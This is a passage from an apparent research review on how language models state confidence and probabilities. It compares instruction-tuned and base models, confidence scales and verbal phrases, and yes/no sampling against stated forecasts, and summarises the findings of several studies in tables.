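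To see what later training does, researchers compare a base model, which has only been through pretraining, with the version its developer has trained to follow instructions. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compares three such pairs on three sets of questions. The table gives the results on MMLU, the set Dai and Wang also used, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Each cell shows the base model's result first and the instruction-tuned model's second.

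| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% → 68% | 48% → 92% | 0.17 → 0.24 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 60% → 60% | 85% → 92% | 0.37 → 0.35 | 0.01 → 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72% → 72% | 60% → 69% | 0.41 → 0.30 | 0.04 → 0.21 |

Stated confidence rose in all nine comparisons, often with little change in accuracy. Its calibration improved in six of the nine, partly because some base models had stated confidence far below their accuracy. On a set of easy science questions, for instance, base Llama was right 82% of the time but gave an average confidence of 49%. Token probabilities were well calibrated in the base models but became less so in all nine comparisons.

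*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise in both measures among 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Instruction-tuned models tended to have higher stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, and higher token probabilities for their chosen answers. Tuning therefore changes a model's internal signals as well as what it writes. The tuned models' stated confidence was also less well calibrated on average, with an ECE of 0.29 against 0.19 for base models.

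Across questions within a task, the average correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities was only 0.135, partly because both clustered near their maximum. Putting criticism, approval or even irrelevant remarks before the question raised stated confidence but didn't bring it closer to the token probabilities.

Neither comparison shows which step of later training is responsible. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* summarizes a 2026 study by Xie and colleagues in which training on example answers tended to produce calibrated confidence, while training to maximize a reward tended to produce overconfidence.

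Rewards can explain why a model writes 95 instead of 60, but not why it writes 95 instead of 94. Some clustering also seems to exist before models are trained with rewards. Zhang and colleagues found that small base models often rated their answers 8 or 10. This evidence is limited because the models' prompts contained two worked examples with ratings, and such ratings influence the ones a model gives.

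### Does a model have a finer estimate than it states?

A model might write coarse numbers because it has no finer estimate, or because it has one but doesn't express it in its answer. Researchers have tried to find out which is true by reading and changing the model's activations. A model processes each token in a series of layers. The activations in one layer depend on those in the layer before, at the same token and earlier ones, but never at later tokens.

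Kumaran and colleagues used this fact to find out when a model computes its confidence. They gave Gemma 3 27B a prompt containing a trivia question, the answer it had given earlier, a line break, and then a request to rate its confidence in that answer using one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). The activations at the line break could not depend on the request, because it came later. If the model worked out its confidence only on request, changing those activations should not have systematically affected the rating.

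It did affect the rating, in several experiments:

- The researchers shifted the activations at the line break toward those typical of high-confidence answers, and the ratings rose. Shifting them toward those typical of low-confidence answers made the ratings fall. The same changes at the next token did nothing.
- They copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer on the page were the same as before. Copying between two high-confidence questions had no such effect.
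- They replaced the answer's activations with averages, which sent the ratings to the lowest phrase. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in a single layer, recovered 24% of the lost confidence. Restoring them at the next token recovered none.
- They stopped the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its rating, from drawing directly on the question and answer. This changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. In a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking access to the line break changed about 21%.

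The effects at the line break peaked in layers 21 to 25, and those at the end of the prompt peaked in layers 30 to 35. The experiments suggest that the model evaluates its answer right after processing it, stores the result and retrieves it when asked for a rating. Kumaran and colleagues call this the main route but not necessarily the only one. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, replacing the activations at the line break with averages had no effect on the rating, probably because the chain of thought held the same information.

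They also asked what the stored signal represents, and found that Gemma's ratings draw on more than how probable the answer's tokens were when the model wrote them. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in the ratings, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Even so, the ratings were slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the average log probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

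So a rating is more than a number the model produces out of habit when asked. But each phrase in the main experiments covered a ten-point range, so the results don't show whether the stored signal distinguishes 85% from 90%.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models have better information than they state. They measured how often models got each question right over 50 attempts, then fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict this from the activations. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions. Another probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The two relied on almost unrelated patterns of activation, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same pattern and 0 no relation. Using the accuracy probe to adjust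 the activations behind stated confidence reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that probes did better than stated confidence in all three subject areas it tested, though the gains in mathematics were modest.

One objection is that the probes learn from a record of right and wrong answers, which the model does not have when it writes a rating. The model also may not use the information that a probe can extract. At several tokens, Kumaran and colleagues could read confidence from the activations, but changing those activations had no effect on the rating. Miao and Ungar may have found a weaker link between confidence and accuracy because they mainly studied ratings that a model gave without first writing an answer, so it had no answer to evaluate.

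Some process inside the model also seems to inflate the confidence it states. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for this process in two small instruction-tuned models by replacing confident wrong answers with correct ones and tracking which parts of the model responded. A few components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the excess confidence. Adjusting ten of them reduced the ECE on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5 3B and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama 3.2 3B. Much of that gain could come from lowering every rating, which would correct the overconfidence without making the ratings finer.

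There is fair evidence that models' activations contain more information about their confidence than the models express, but no evidence yet that they contain an estimate accurate to within a few percentage points. Forecasts may also work differently from quiz answers. On quiz questions, Gemma stored its confidence after it had an answer to evaluate. When someone asks a model directly for the probability of an event, the number is the answer, so the model has no earlier answer to evaluate unless it first writes "Yes" or "No" or reasons to a conclusion.

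## Do shorter scales or words work better than percentages?

If models lose information about their confidence by answering with only a few round percentages, another format might preserve more of it. Shorter scales, labeled ranges, and words such as "likely" mostly do better than percentages on quiz questions. But much of the advantage may come from lowering overconfident ratings, which recalibration can also do. There is also almost no evidence on how these formats perform in forecasting.

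### Scales from 0–5 to 0–100

Dai and Wang had seven models answer quiz questions and rate their confidence on five scales, which ran from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. They judged each scale by how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. They rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1 and counted it as high if it exceeded a fixed cutoff. Then they converted the share of right answers with high ratings and the share of wrong answers with high ratings to z-scores (positions on a standard normal curve), and subtracted the second from the first. If 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong answers get high ratings, the result is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68, and if the two shares are equal, it is 0.

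Dai and Wang call this result meta-d′, a term from psychology. They divide it by d′, which is meant to represent all the information about correctness available to the model. A ratio of 0.92 would then mean that the ratings capture 92% of that information. The table shows the ratios, averaged over three sets of questions.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
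| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The 0–20 scale was best for every model and the 0–5 scale was worst. People, by contrast, do best with five to seven options, according to psychological research that Dai and Wang cite.

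Greater precision cannot explain the 0–20 scale's advantage over 0–100, because its 21 values match the multiples of five that models mostly use on the 0–100 scale. The models used these values differently on the two scales. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2's ratings were about as varied as an even spread over three values on the 0–100 scale and over seven on the 0–20 scale.

On the 0–20 scale, GPT-5.2 still gave mostly round numbers, with 61% of its ratings at 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, which are 25 percentage points apart. It did not simply divide its old ratings by five, which would have turned the 95s it had given 41% of its answers into 19s.

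### How solid is the case for 0–20?

In psychology, d′ measures performance on the task itself, such as telling a faint tone from silence. Dai and Wang instead calculate it from the confidence ratings, as they do meta-d′, but with a different cutoff. On the 0–100 scale, their results imply a d′ between 1.9 and 2.0 for every model, although some models were much more accurate than others. The ratio therefore shows little more than meta-d′ does.

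The cutoff between high and low ratings also falls at a different point on each scale. Dai and Wang tried cutoffs of 0.9 and 0.95, but it is unclear which one produced the results above. The next table shows which ratings count as high.

| Scale | Cut at 0.9 | Cut at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 19 and 20 | 20 |
| 0–50 | 46 to 50 | 48 to 50 |
| 0–100 | 91 to 100 | 96 to 100 |

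On the two shortest scales, only the maximum counts as high. A model that rated its right answers 9 out of 10 and its wrong answers 6 would separate them perfectly but have a meta-d′ near zero. The poor results for 0–5 and 0–10 may therefore be partly due to the measure. The comparison between 0–20 and 0–100 is fairer, because the equivalent ratings 19 and 95 fall on the same side of both cuts, as do 18 and 90.

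Calibration error does not depend on these cuts, and it too was lowest on the 0–20 scale for all six main models. But most of this gain may come from how ECE groups the ratings. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.082 on the 0–100 scale and 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. Switching to bins with equal numbers of answers lowered these to 0.051 and 0.048, so the 0–20 scale's advantage shrank from 0.028 to 0.003. For Llama 4 Maverick, it shrank from 0.033 to 0.003.

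The results are also surprisingly uniform. The 0–20 scale raised GPT-5.2's ratio by exactly 0.03 on all three sets of questions. On the multiple-choice set, the gain was 0.03 at all three temperatures and under all three prompts, including one that reversed the meaning of the scale. Llama 4 Maverick's gain was 0.07 on every set and at every temperature. With roughly 1,000 questions in each set, chance alone should have produced more variation. Dai and Wang's 95% interval for GPT-5.2's gain in meta-d′ runs from 0.03 to 0.14, which corresponds to a gain in the ratio of roughly 0.015 to 0.07.

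In the experiment, the models worked through the math problems step by step, but on the other questions they could give only an answer and a rating. The prompt included no instruction to think about how sure they were. A model that considers its confidence before rating it might be less sensitive to the scale.

Dai and Wang found a clearer effect when they raised the bottom of the scale. A scale from 20 to 100 worked about as well as 0–100, but one from 60 to 100 lowered the ratio for all six models and doubled GPT-5.2's ECE to 0.16. The models kept giving numbers near the top, even though 90 was now only three quarters of the way from no confidence to certainty. The cuts cannot explain the higher ECE, but they may explain part of the lower ratio, because a rating of 95 is above the 0.9 cut on the 0–100 scale and below it on the 60–100 scale.

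A 0–20 scale is therefore a reasonable choice for confidence ratings and loses almost no precision. Whether it makes the ratings noticeably better is still uncertain.

### Ranges with labels

A model can also choose from a list of labeled ranges. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave models ten ranges, including "likely" (60–70%), "highly likely" (80–90%) and "almost certain" (90–100%). The models answered a question, assessed their confidence step by step and then picked a phrase. Each phrase counted as the midpoint of its range, so "almost certain" meant 95%.

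In an appendix, Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the phrases alone and with a bare number such as 0.95. The table averages their results over seven models with about 32 billion parameters each, three of them reasoning models. It leaves out an eighth, Qwen3 in its thinking mode, because its published results for labeled ranges are identical to another model's, probably by mistake. The models correctly answered about 74% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA and about 53% of the factual questions in NonambigQA.

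| Format | TriviaQA: ECE | Brier score | AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase with range | 0.10 | 0.168 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.294 | 0.70 |
| Phrase alone | 0.10 | 0.161 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.281 | 0.70 |
| Bare number | 0.16 | 0.190 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.354 | 0.72 |

Bare numbers gave a worse Brier score than labeled ranges for every model on both sets, and a worse ECE in 12 of 14 cases. This held for both reasoning and ordinary models. On TriviaQA, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen scored 0.157 with labeled ranges and 0.202 with bare numbers. Its ordinary version scored 0.176 with labeled ranges, so format mattered more here than the ability to reason.

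The AUROC column shows that bare numbers ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably in 10 of the 14 cases, even though the numbers were mostly too high.

Labeled ranges may help partly because they cap a model's rating at 95%, whereas a model that writes its own number can write 100%. Suppose a model that always picks "almost certain" switches to always writing 100%. Its Brier score rises by about 0.022 if it is right 75% of the time, and by about 0.045 if it is right 53% of the time. The average differences in the table are 0.022 and 0.060. It is unclear how often the models wrote 100%, but the lower ceiling could account for much of the benefit. If so, someone with a record of the model's past answers could recalibrate its bare numbers and perhaps do better than with labels.

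Labels also didn't stop the clustering. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose one of the top two ranges for more than 80% of the TriviaQA questions. R1-Distill-Qwen spread its answers more widely but rarely went below the 50–60% range.

Yoon and colleagues traced the better calibration of reasoning models to the reasoning they write before answering. Reasoning about the question helped more than assessing confidence. With labeled ranges, R1-Distill-Qwen's Brier score on TriviaQA, where lower is better, rose from 0.157 to 0.166 when the researchers cut the model's assessment of its own confidence. It rose to 0.179 when they also removed the passages in which the model considered alternatives or changed course, and to 0.206 with no reasoning at all.

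### An earlier comparison with mixed results

Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024) also found evidence for shorter scales and words in a small experiment, reported in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small, now dated model, to state its confidence in one of three ways and tested it on multiple-choice questions. The ECE was 0.319 with numbers from 0 to 100, 0.161 with numbers from 0 to 10, and 0.159 with words. They concluded that models have trouble interpreting numbers on a fine scale.

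In the same paper's main experiments, where the model answered using a retrieved document, words did much worse than numbers from 0 to 10. Across two sets of general questions and two search methods, the ECE was 0.44 to 0.47 for words and 0.18 to 0.19 for numbers. Words also separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with an AUROC of about 0.57, compared with 0.67 to 0.73 for numbers.

On three sets of medical questions, words were better calibrated than numbers on one, slightly better on another and slightly worse on the third. In both formats, confidence was about as good as chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with every AUROC close to 0.5. Jang and colleagues did not test a 0–100 scale in these experiments. Their results support a short scale over a long one in a single comparison and do not show that words are better than numbers.

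### What a phrase is worth

Phrases work well only if the model and the reader agree on roughly what they mean, because converting a phrase into a number can add error. Suppose a model says "likely" when it puts an event at 70%, and a conversion table turns "likely" into 80%. If 70% was right, the conversion adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score, far more than rounding to the nearest five percentage points would.

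*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* compares 19 models with people on 11 phrases. The models gave each phrase a number from 0 to 100, and the human figures came from a review of 20 older studies. The models put the phrases in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the other phrases higher probabilities than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. People disagree about this word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50.

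Models raised the probabilities they assigned to negative phrases such as "unlikely" by about 2 points more on average than those for positive phrases, but the evidence for this difference is weak. If a model also uses "unlikely" for higher probabilities than people do, a person who reads "side effects are unlikely" will infer a smaller risk than the model estimated.

The models were more consistent than people in one way. The values given to "likely" and "unlikely" should sum to 100. People's average values summed to 85, and the models' to about 96.

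An older study, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), found larger gaps when it compared models with a survey of 123 people. GPT-4 differed significantly from people on 12 of 17 phrases. Its median was 15 points away from theirs for "likely" and 10 points away for "unlikely", but it matched them on "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". When Tang and colleagues asked in Chinese instead of English, GPT-4's median for "we doubt" moved by 40 points.

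### From numbers to phrases and back

These studies asked models to interpret phrases, but a forecaster has to produce them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested that skill separately. It gave nine models a list of 100 probability estimates, supposedly from another program, for an event such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis. The estimates clustered around a value between 5% and 95%. The models then had to describe the event's likelihood using one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They didn't have to forecast anything, so any error came from reading the numbers or choosing the words.

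GPT-5.4 did this well. It always gave the same phrase for the same central value, whatever the event, and the meanings experts assign to its phrases were on average 8 points from the central values. Some of that error was unavoidable, because seven phrases had to cover ten values. Seven of the other models, most of them small, were off by 24 to 41 points. Telling the models the central value, instead of having them work it out from the list, did not help, so their main difficulty was apparently choosing the words.

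Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also tried a list of five phrases. GPT-5.4's score for keeping the phrases in the right order fell from 0.96 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. The shorter list may have had little to do with the drop, because the score also penalizes unused phrases and the five phrases came from a different source. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that fewer options make the task easier.

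The models also had to say how certain the estimates were, using phrases from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". All nine, including GPT-5.4, used only the moderate phrases, no matter how tightly the estimates clustered. A phrase such as "somewhat certain" in a forecast may therefore carry little information.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tests both directions together in a round-trip test, where a model converts a number to a phrase and then converts the phrase back to a number. Each model did this 150 times. The table shows the average distance between the original and returned numbers.

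| Model | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 |

A model that always returned 50, whatever the phrase, would be off by 25 points on average, so the mappings in the last two rows are useless in practice. The best models had much smaller errors. GPT-5.5 returned 15 different numbers, and its average error would have been about 1.7 points if it had used them with perfect consistency. The rest of its error came from inconsistency between the two steps.

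An average error of 4.5 points adds at least 0.002 to the expected Brier score of a forecaster who knows the true chance. Dividing the scale into seven equal ranges adds about the same amount on average. A large recent model therefore loses only a little accuracy by putting a probability into words. The loss is larger if the person or model reading the phrase interprets it differently.

Some models also changed their phrase when given the same number again. GPT-5.4 almost always used the same phrase, but Gemma 4 8B used about three different phrases in every five attempts.

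A forecaster can assign probabilities to a model's verbal labels by recording how often events given each label happen. If the events that a model calls "likely" happen 75% of the time, "likely" should count as 75%, even if the model or the public would give the word a different number. This takes a fair amount of data, since the standard error is still about 4 percentage points after 100 events with that label, and rarely used labels take longer to reach that many.

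### The case for words in people

The idea that words could work better than numbers is older than language models. *The Estimation of Subjective Probabilities via Categorical Judgments of Uncertainty* (Zimmer, 2013) describes five experiments on people and, despite its date, cites nothing later than 1984. Zimmer argues that people handle uncertainty more easily in words because language comes more naturally to them than calculation does.

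To compare the two formats fairly, Zimmer first measured what each person meant by each phrase. People looked at patterns of dots on a screen, of which between 5% and 95% were white, and described in words how frequent the white dots were. These personal meanings agreed well with how often people were right on test questions they had described with the same phrases.

Zimmer compared words with numbers in an experiment on how people revise their beliefs. In this kind of task, you are given one of two bags, each equally likely. One contains 70% red balls and the other 30%. If you draw a red ball and put it back, the chance that you have the mostly red bag is 70%. If you then draw another red ball, the chance rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. People asked for numbers in such tasks usually revise their estimates too little, which is known as conservatism. In Zimmer's experiment, people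 who answered in words came close to the correct values, while people who answered in numbers did only slightly better than those in the original study of conservatism.

Another experiment is the only one in this section that used real forecasts. Zimmer asked 24 bank clerks who dealt in foreign exchange to predict how the dollar would stand against the German mark four weeks later. Half gave a percentage change, and half answered in their own words, as they would to a client. Zimmer converted the words to numbers and found that the verbal predictions were more accurate and more consistent.

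The paper gives no error figures for this experiment, and all 24 clerks seem to have made predictions about the same exchange rate on the same occasion, so the group that leaned in the right direction may have been lucky. The clerks' explanations are more informative. Those who answered in words considered both statistics, such as economic growth, and unquantified factors, such as the stability of the German government. Those who had to give a percentage mentioned only factors usually expressed in numbers.

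The same reasons probably don't apply to language models. Numbers and phrases are both tokens, so a number isn't obviously harder for a model to produce. But asking for a number might narrow what a model considers before it answers, as it did with the clerks. Someone could test this by asking a reasoning model for the same forecasts in both formats and comparing the evidence in its chain of thought.

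### Would these formats improve a forecast?

The claim that words and ranges work better than numbers is strongest for calibration on quiz questions, in overconfident models that have not been recalibrated. It is weaker for discrimination, where bare numbers often did better in Yoon and colleagues' experiment. Jang and colleagues found that words can also do much worse than numbers.

No published study seems to have asked a model to forecast the same events in percentages, on a shorter scale and in words, and then scored all three against the outcomes. The quiz results may well not apply to forecasts. Most ratings in a quiz are near the top of the scale, so a ceiling of 95% corrects some of the overconfidence. For forecasts of events that mostly do not happen, the lowest option matters more. Counting "almost no chance" as 5% helps a model that would otherwise say 0% for events that happen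 5% of the time, but hurts one that can tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk.

Evidence from human forecasters supports this. When Friedman and colleagues rounded people's forecasts to seven ranges, ordinary forecasters lost very little accuracy, while superforecasters lost a good deal. A coarse format is therefore safest for a model that forecasts poorly, but it could erase more useful distinctions as the model improves.

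## Do yes/no answers give a better probability than a stated number?

The most direct test on forecasts suggests that they do not. Yang and colleagues compared the two formats on 100 events from Prophet Arena. Each event contains one or more yes/no questions, such as whether a particular team will win a title. Five models answered in three ways:

- They stated the probability of "Yes".
- They answered "Yes" or "No" ten times, and the share of "Yes" answers became the forecast.
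- They did the same but added a confidence score to each answer, and more confident answers counted for more.

| Model | Brier: stated | Brier: yes-frequency | Brier: weighted | ECE: stated | ECE: yes-frequency | ECE: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.165 | 0.239 | 0.181 | 0.020 | 0.071 | 0.046 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.166 | 0.231 | 0.201 | 0.036 | 0.110 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.173 | 0.241 | 0.189 | 0.046 | 0.071 | 0.050 |
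| Grok 4 | 0.186 | 0.238 | 0.205 | 0.117 | 0.115 | 0.091 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.196 | 0.267 | 0.214 | 0.153 | 0.129 | 0.125 |

Using the plain yes-frequency as the probability worsened every model's Brier score by 0.052 to 0.074. That is a large drop in accuracy on this benchmark, where a leading model and a weak one differ by about 0.035. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Four of the models barely beat that score, and Llama 4 Scout did worse than it.

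Calibration error (ECE) rose for three models, stayed about the same for Grok 4 and fell for Llama 4 Scout. Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout were the two models whose stated probabilities were poorly calibrated.

GPT-5's yes-frequencies had an ECE of only 0.071 but a Brier score close to that of a constant 50%. One reason for the discrepancy is that ECE doesn't measure discrimination. Another may be that the two metrics weight events differently. Yang and colleagues average the Brier score within each event first, so every event counts equally, but they define ECE over all the questions together. An event with fifty candidates, nearly all of whom will lose, therefore counts fifty times in the ECE. A model that keeps answering "No" for the losers looks well calibrated on that event, whatever it does elsewhere.

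Weighting the yes/no answers by confidence, which is itself a stated number, removed about two thirds of the loss in accuracy. All five models still did better when they stated a probability directly.

The comparison favored yes/no answers by using ten runs per question for them and only one for the stated probability. But it probably also put them at a disadvantage, because Prophet Arena's standard prompt includes the market's current prices, which are already good forecasts. A model can copy a price of 63 cents into a stated probability of 63%, but it cannot easily copy it into a series of yes/no answers. A test without prices would show how much of the stated probability's advantage comes from copying.

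### Why voting loses information

Yang and colleagues point out that ten answers can only produce forecasts in steps of 0.1. That explains very little of the loss, because rounding a correct probability to the nearest tenth adds at most 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. Random variation in the answers can add more. If a model answers "Yes" with probability f, using the share of "Yes" in ten answers instead of f adds f(1 − f)/10, which is at most 0.025, still less than half of the smallest loss in the table. The underlying probabilities of answering "Yes" must therefore have been worse forecasts than the stated numbers.

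One likely reason is that a model answers "Yes" more consistently than its belief warrants. Suppose the odds of a "Yes" answer are the odds the model assigns to the event, raised to the power k. The yes-frequency matches the belief when k is 1, and the model always gives the answer it considers likelier when k is very large. The table shows values of k in between, with the penalty calculated for a model whose belief is correct.

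| Belief | Share of "Yes", k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | Chance that ten answers are all "Yes", k = 5 | Cost in Brier score, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 73% | 4% | 0.033 |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 88% | 29% | 0.080 |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99% | 87% | 0.082 |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9% | 99% | 0.040 |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 0.010 |

The value of 5 is only an illustration, but it produces losses of about the size seen on Prophet Arena. Someone who knew k could convert a share of 88% back into a belief of 60%. This conversion fails when all the answers are the same. With k at 5, a model that believes 80% answers "No" about once in 1,000 attempts, and one that believes 90% about once in 59,000. Ten answers are too few to distinguish these beliefs, which imply very different decisions about, say, how much insurance to buy.

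Right-or-wrong grading rewards a high k. If an event has a 70% chance, a model that answers "Yes" 70% of the time is right 58% of the time on average, while a model that always answers "Yes" is right 70% of the time. In experiments with threshold questions, stronger models did decide more sharply, so the problem may grow as models improve.

Even if k were exactly 1, the method would need many answers to keep sampling error small. Ten answers have a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. Rounding to a multiple of five moves a forecast by at most 2.5 points, and reducing the standard error to that level takes 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.025² = 336 answers when the true share of yes answers is 70%. A reasoning model would have to write 336 chains of thought to reach a precision that a single stated number can express. A higher k reduces the sampling error, but only because the answers then carry less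 information about the belief.

### A lean toward "Yes"

Yang and colleagues also asked the models to state the probability that the event would happen and, separately, the probability that it would not. They then averaged the first number with 100% minus the second. Suppose a model overstates the probability of whatever the question mentions, and gives 66% for a rate cut and 46% for no cut, which add up to 112%. Subtracting 46% from 100% gives 54%, and averaging that with 66% gives 60%, which cancels out the overstatement.

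This improved calibration for four of the five models, and Yang and colleagues conclude that models tend to be overconfident toward "Yes". The Brier score also improved for four models, by 0.002 to 0.008, but worsened by 0.007 for Llama 4 Scout.

The evidence for a lean toward "Yes" is weaker than it looks, because averaging any two estimates tends to cancel some noise. Yang and colleagues also averaged the answers to four wordings that all asked for the probability of "Yes", which improved the Brier score for all five models and did about as well overall as asking in both directions. Measuring how far the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to more than 100% would be a clearer test. In the older experiment with PaLM 2, the average probabilities for the events and their opposites added up to only 85%, so that model leaned toward "No", which asking in both directions also corrects.

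A small bias toward one answer would distort yes/no answers more than stated numbers. If k is 5 and a question's wording moves a model's belief from 48% to 55%, the stated probability rises by 7 points, but the yes-frequency rises by 33 points, from 40% to 73%. Correcting for this by asking in both directions might have helped more with yes/no answers, but Yang and colleagues did not try it there.

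### Reading the probability of "Yes"

When the token probability of "Yes" is available, reading it directly avoids the sampling error that comes from counting answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested this method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) on Anthropic models that had only been pretrained, the largest with 52 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, each with a right or wrong answer proposed, and asked whether the proposed answer was true or false. The largest model's probability of "True" was well calibrated except near 0 and 100%, where it was overconfident.

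The method worked less well when the models judged answers they had written themselves. Without worked examples in the prompt, the probability of "True" was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 examples improved calibration. Showing the models five of their own attempts at the question also helped, especially on tasks with short answers. All these tests measured confidence in answers that were already right or wrong, not in forecasts.

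Kadavath and colleagues found that models looked badly miscalibrated after training with human feedback, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions. That temperature divides the log-odds by 2.5, which turns 99% into 86%. The training had acted as if it multiplied k by 2.5. They warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

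A year later, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that stated numbers did better. The study tested five models trained with human feedback, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. Token probabilities were unavailable for several of them, so the researchers estimated them from ten samples. One method measured how often the model gave its most common answer. Another took a single answer and measured how often the model called it true, which is a yes-frequency. The table gives ChatGPT's ECE on three sets of quiz questions.

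| Questions | Share calling the answer true | Share giving the commonest answer | Stated confidence | Stated confidence with four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.164 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.312 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.470 | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |

In the last column, ChatGPT listed four possible answers with a probability for each, and the researchers used the highest probability. On two of the three sets, listing alternatives helped more than switching from sampling to stated confidence.

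Stated confidence in a single guess had a lower ECE than the share of sampled answers that matched the most common one in 12 of 15 comparisons, across five models and three question sets. After Tian and colleagues rescaled both measures with a fitted temperature, the advantage was smaller. Stated confidence then had the better Brier score in 10 of 15 comparisons, and the sampled share was better on trivia for four of the five models. Repeated answers therefore contained useful information about confidence, but their scale was badly distorted.

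### Token probabilities in forecasts

Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, compared token probabilities with stated ones on a task closer to forecasting. Models read only the part of a past conversation that came before its outcome, then predicted that outcome, such as whether a discussion between Wikipedia editors would lead to a personal attack. The eight sets of conversations included negotiations and court hearings.

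With Llama 2 70B, an open model trained for chat, stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.250. The token probability of "yes" scored 0.661, far worse than always answering 50%. The researchers then rescaled and shifted the log-odds of both, using a formula fitted to about 250 conversations, and the scores improved to 0.220 and 0.229. Most of the problem was therefore the scale of the probabilities, which a modest record of past outcomes was enough to correct.

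Part of the problem may have been that they used the model's probability for "yes" among all the tokens it might write. Suppose the model assigns 10% to "yes", 5% to "no" and 85% to openings such as "Based on". Their method gives 10%, although "yes" is twice as likely as "no". Comparing only those two tokens would give 67%. Sicilia and colleagues found that the choice between these methods hardly mattered in models they had fine-tuned to answer in this format, but it could matter much more in a model without that training.

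Fine-tuning made the token probability the better method on familiar material. After training on conversations with known outcomes, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 0.210 with its token probability and about 0.228 with stated numbers (lower is better). With four times as much training data, the token probability improved to 0.196, but stated numbers did not improve. On new kinds of conversation, without any adjustment, the two methods scored nearly the same, with 0.233 for the token probability and 0.236 for stated numbers. In another small model, Zephyr 7B, fine-tuning the token probability made forecasts on new material slightly worse.

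These results suggest that stated numbers are safer for someone with no past outcomes to train on, and that a company with thousands of similar cases might do better with token probabilities from a fine-tuned model. But the models tested are old, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current ones.

### What a chain of thought does to the token

When a model reasons before it answers, the token probability of "Yes" reflects how well that answer fits the reasoning it has just written. Suppose a model considers the central-bank question and writes that weak growth makes a cut more likely than not, so the answer is yes. It may then assign "Yes" a probability of 98% because that answer agrees with the previous sentence, even if its reasoning pointed to about a 60% chance of a cut.

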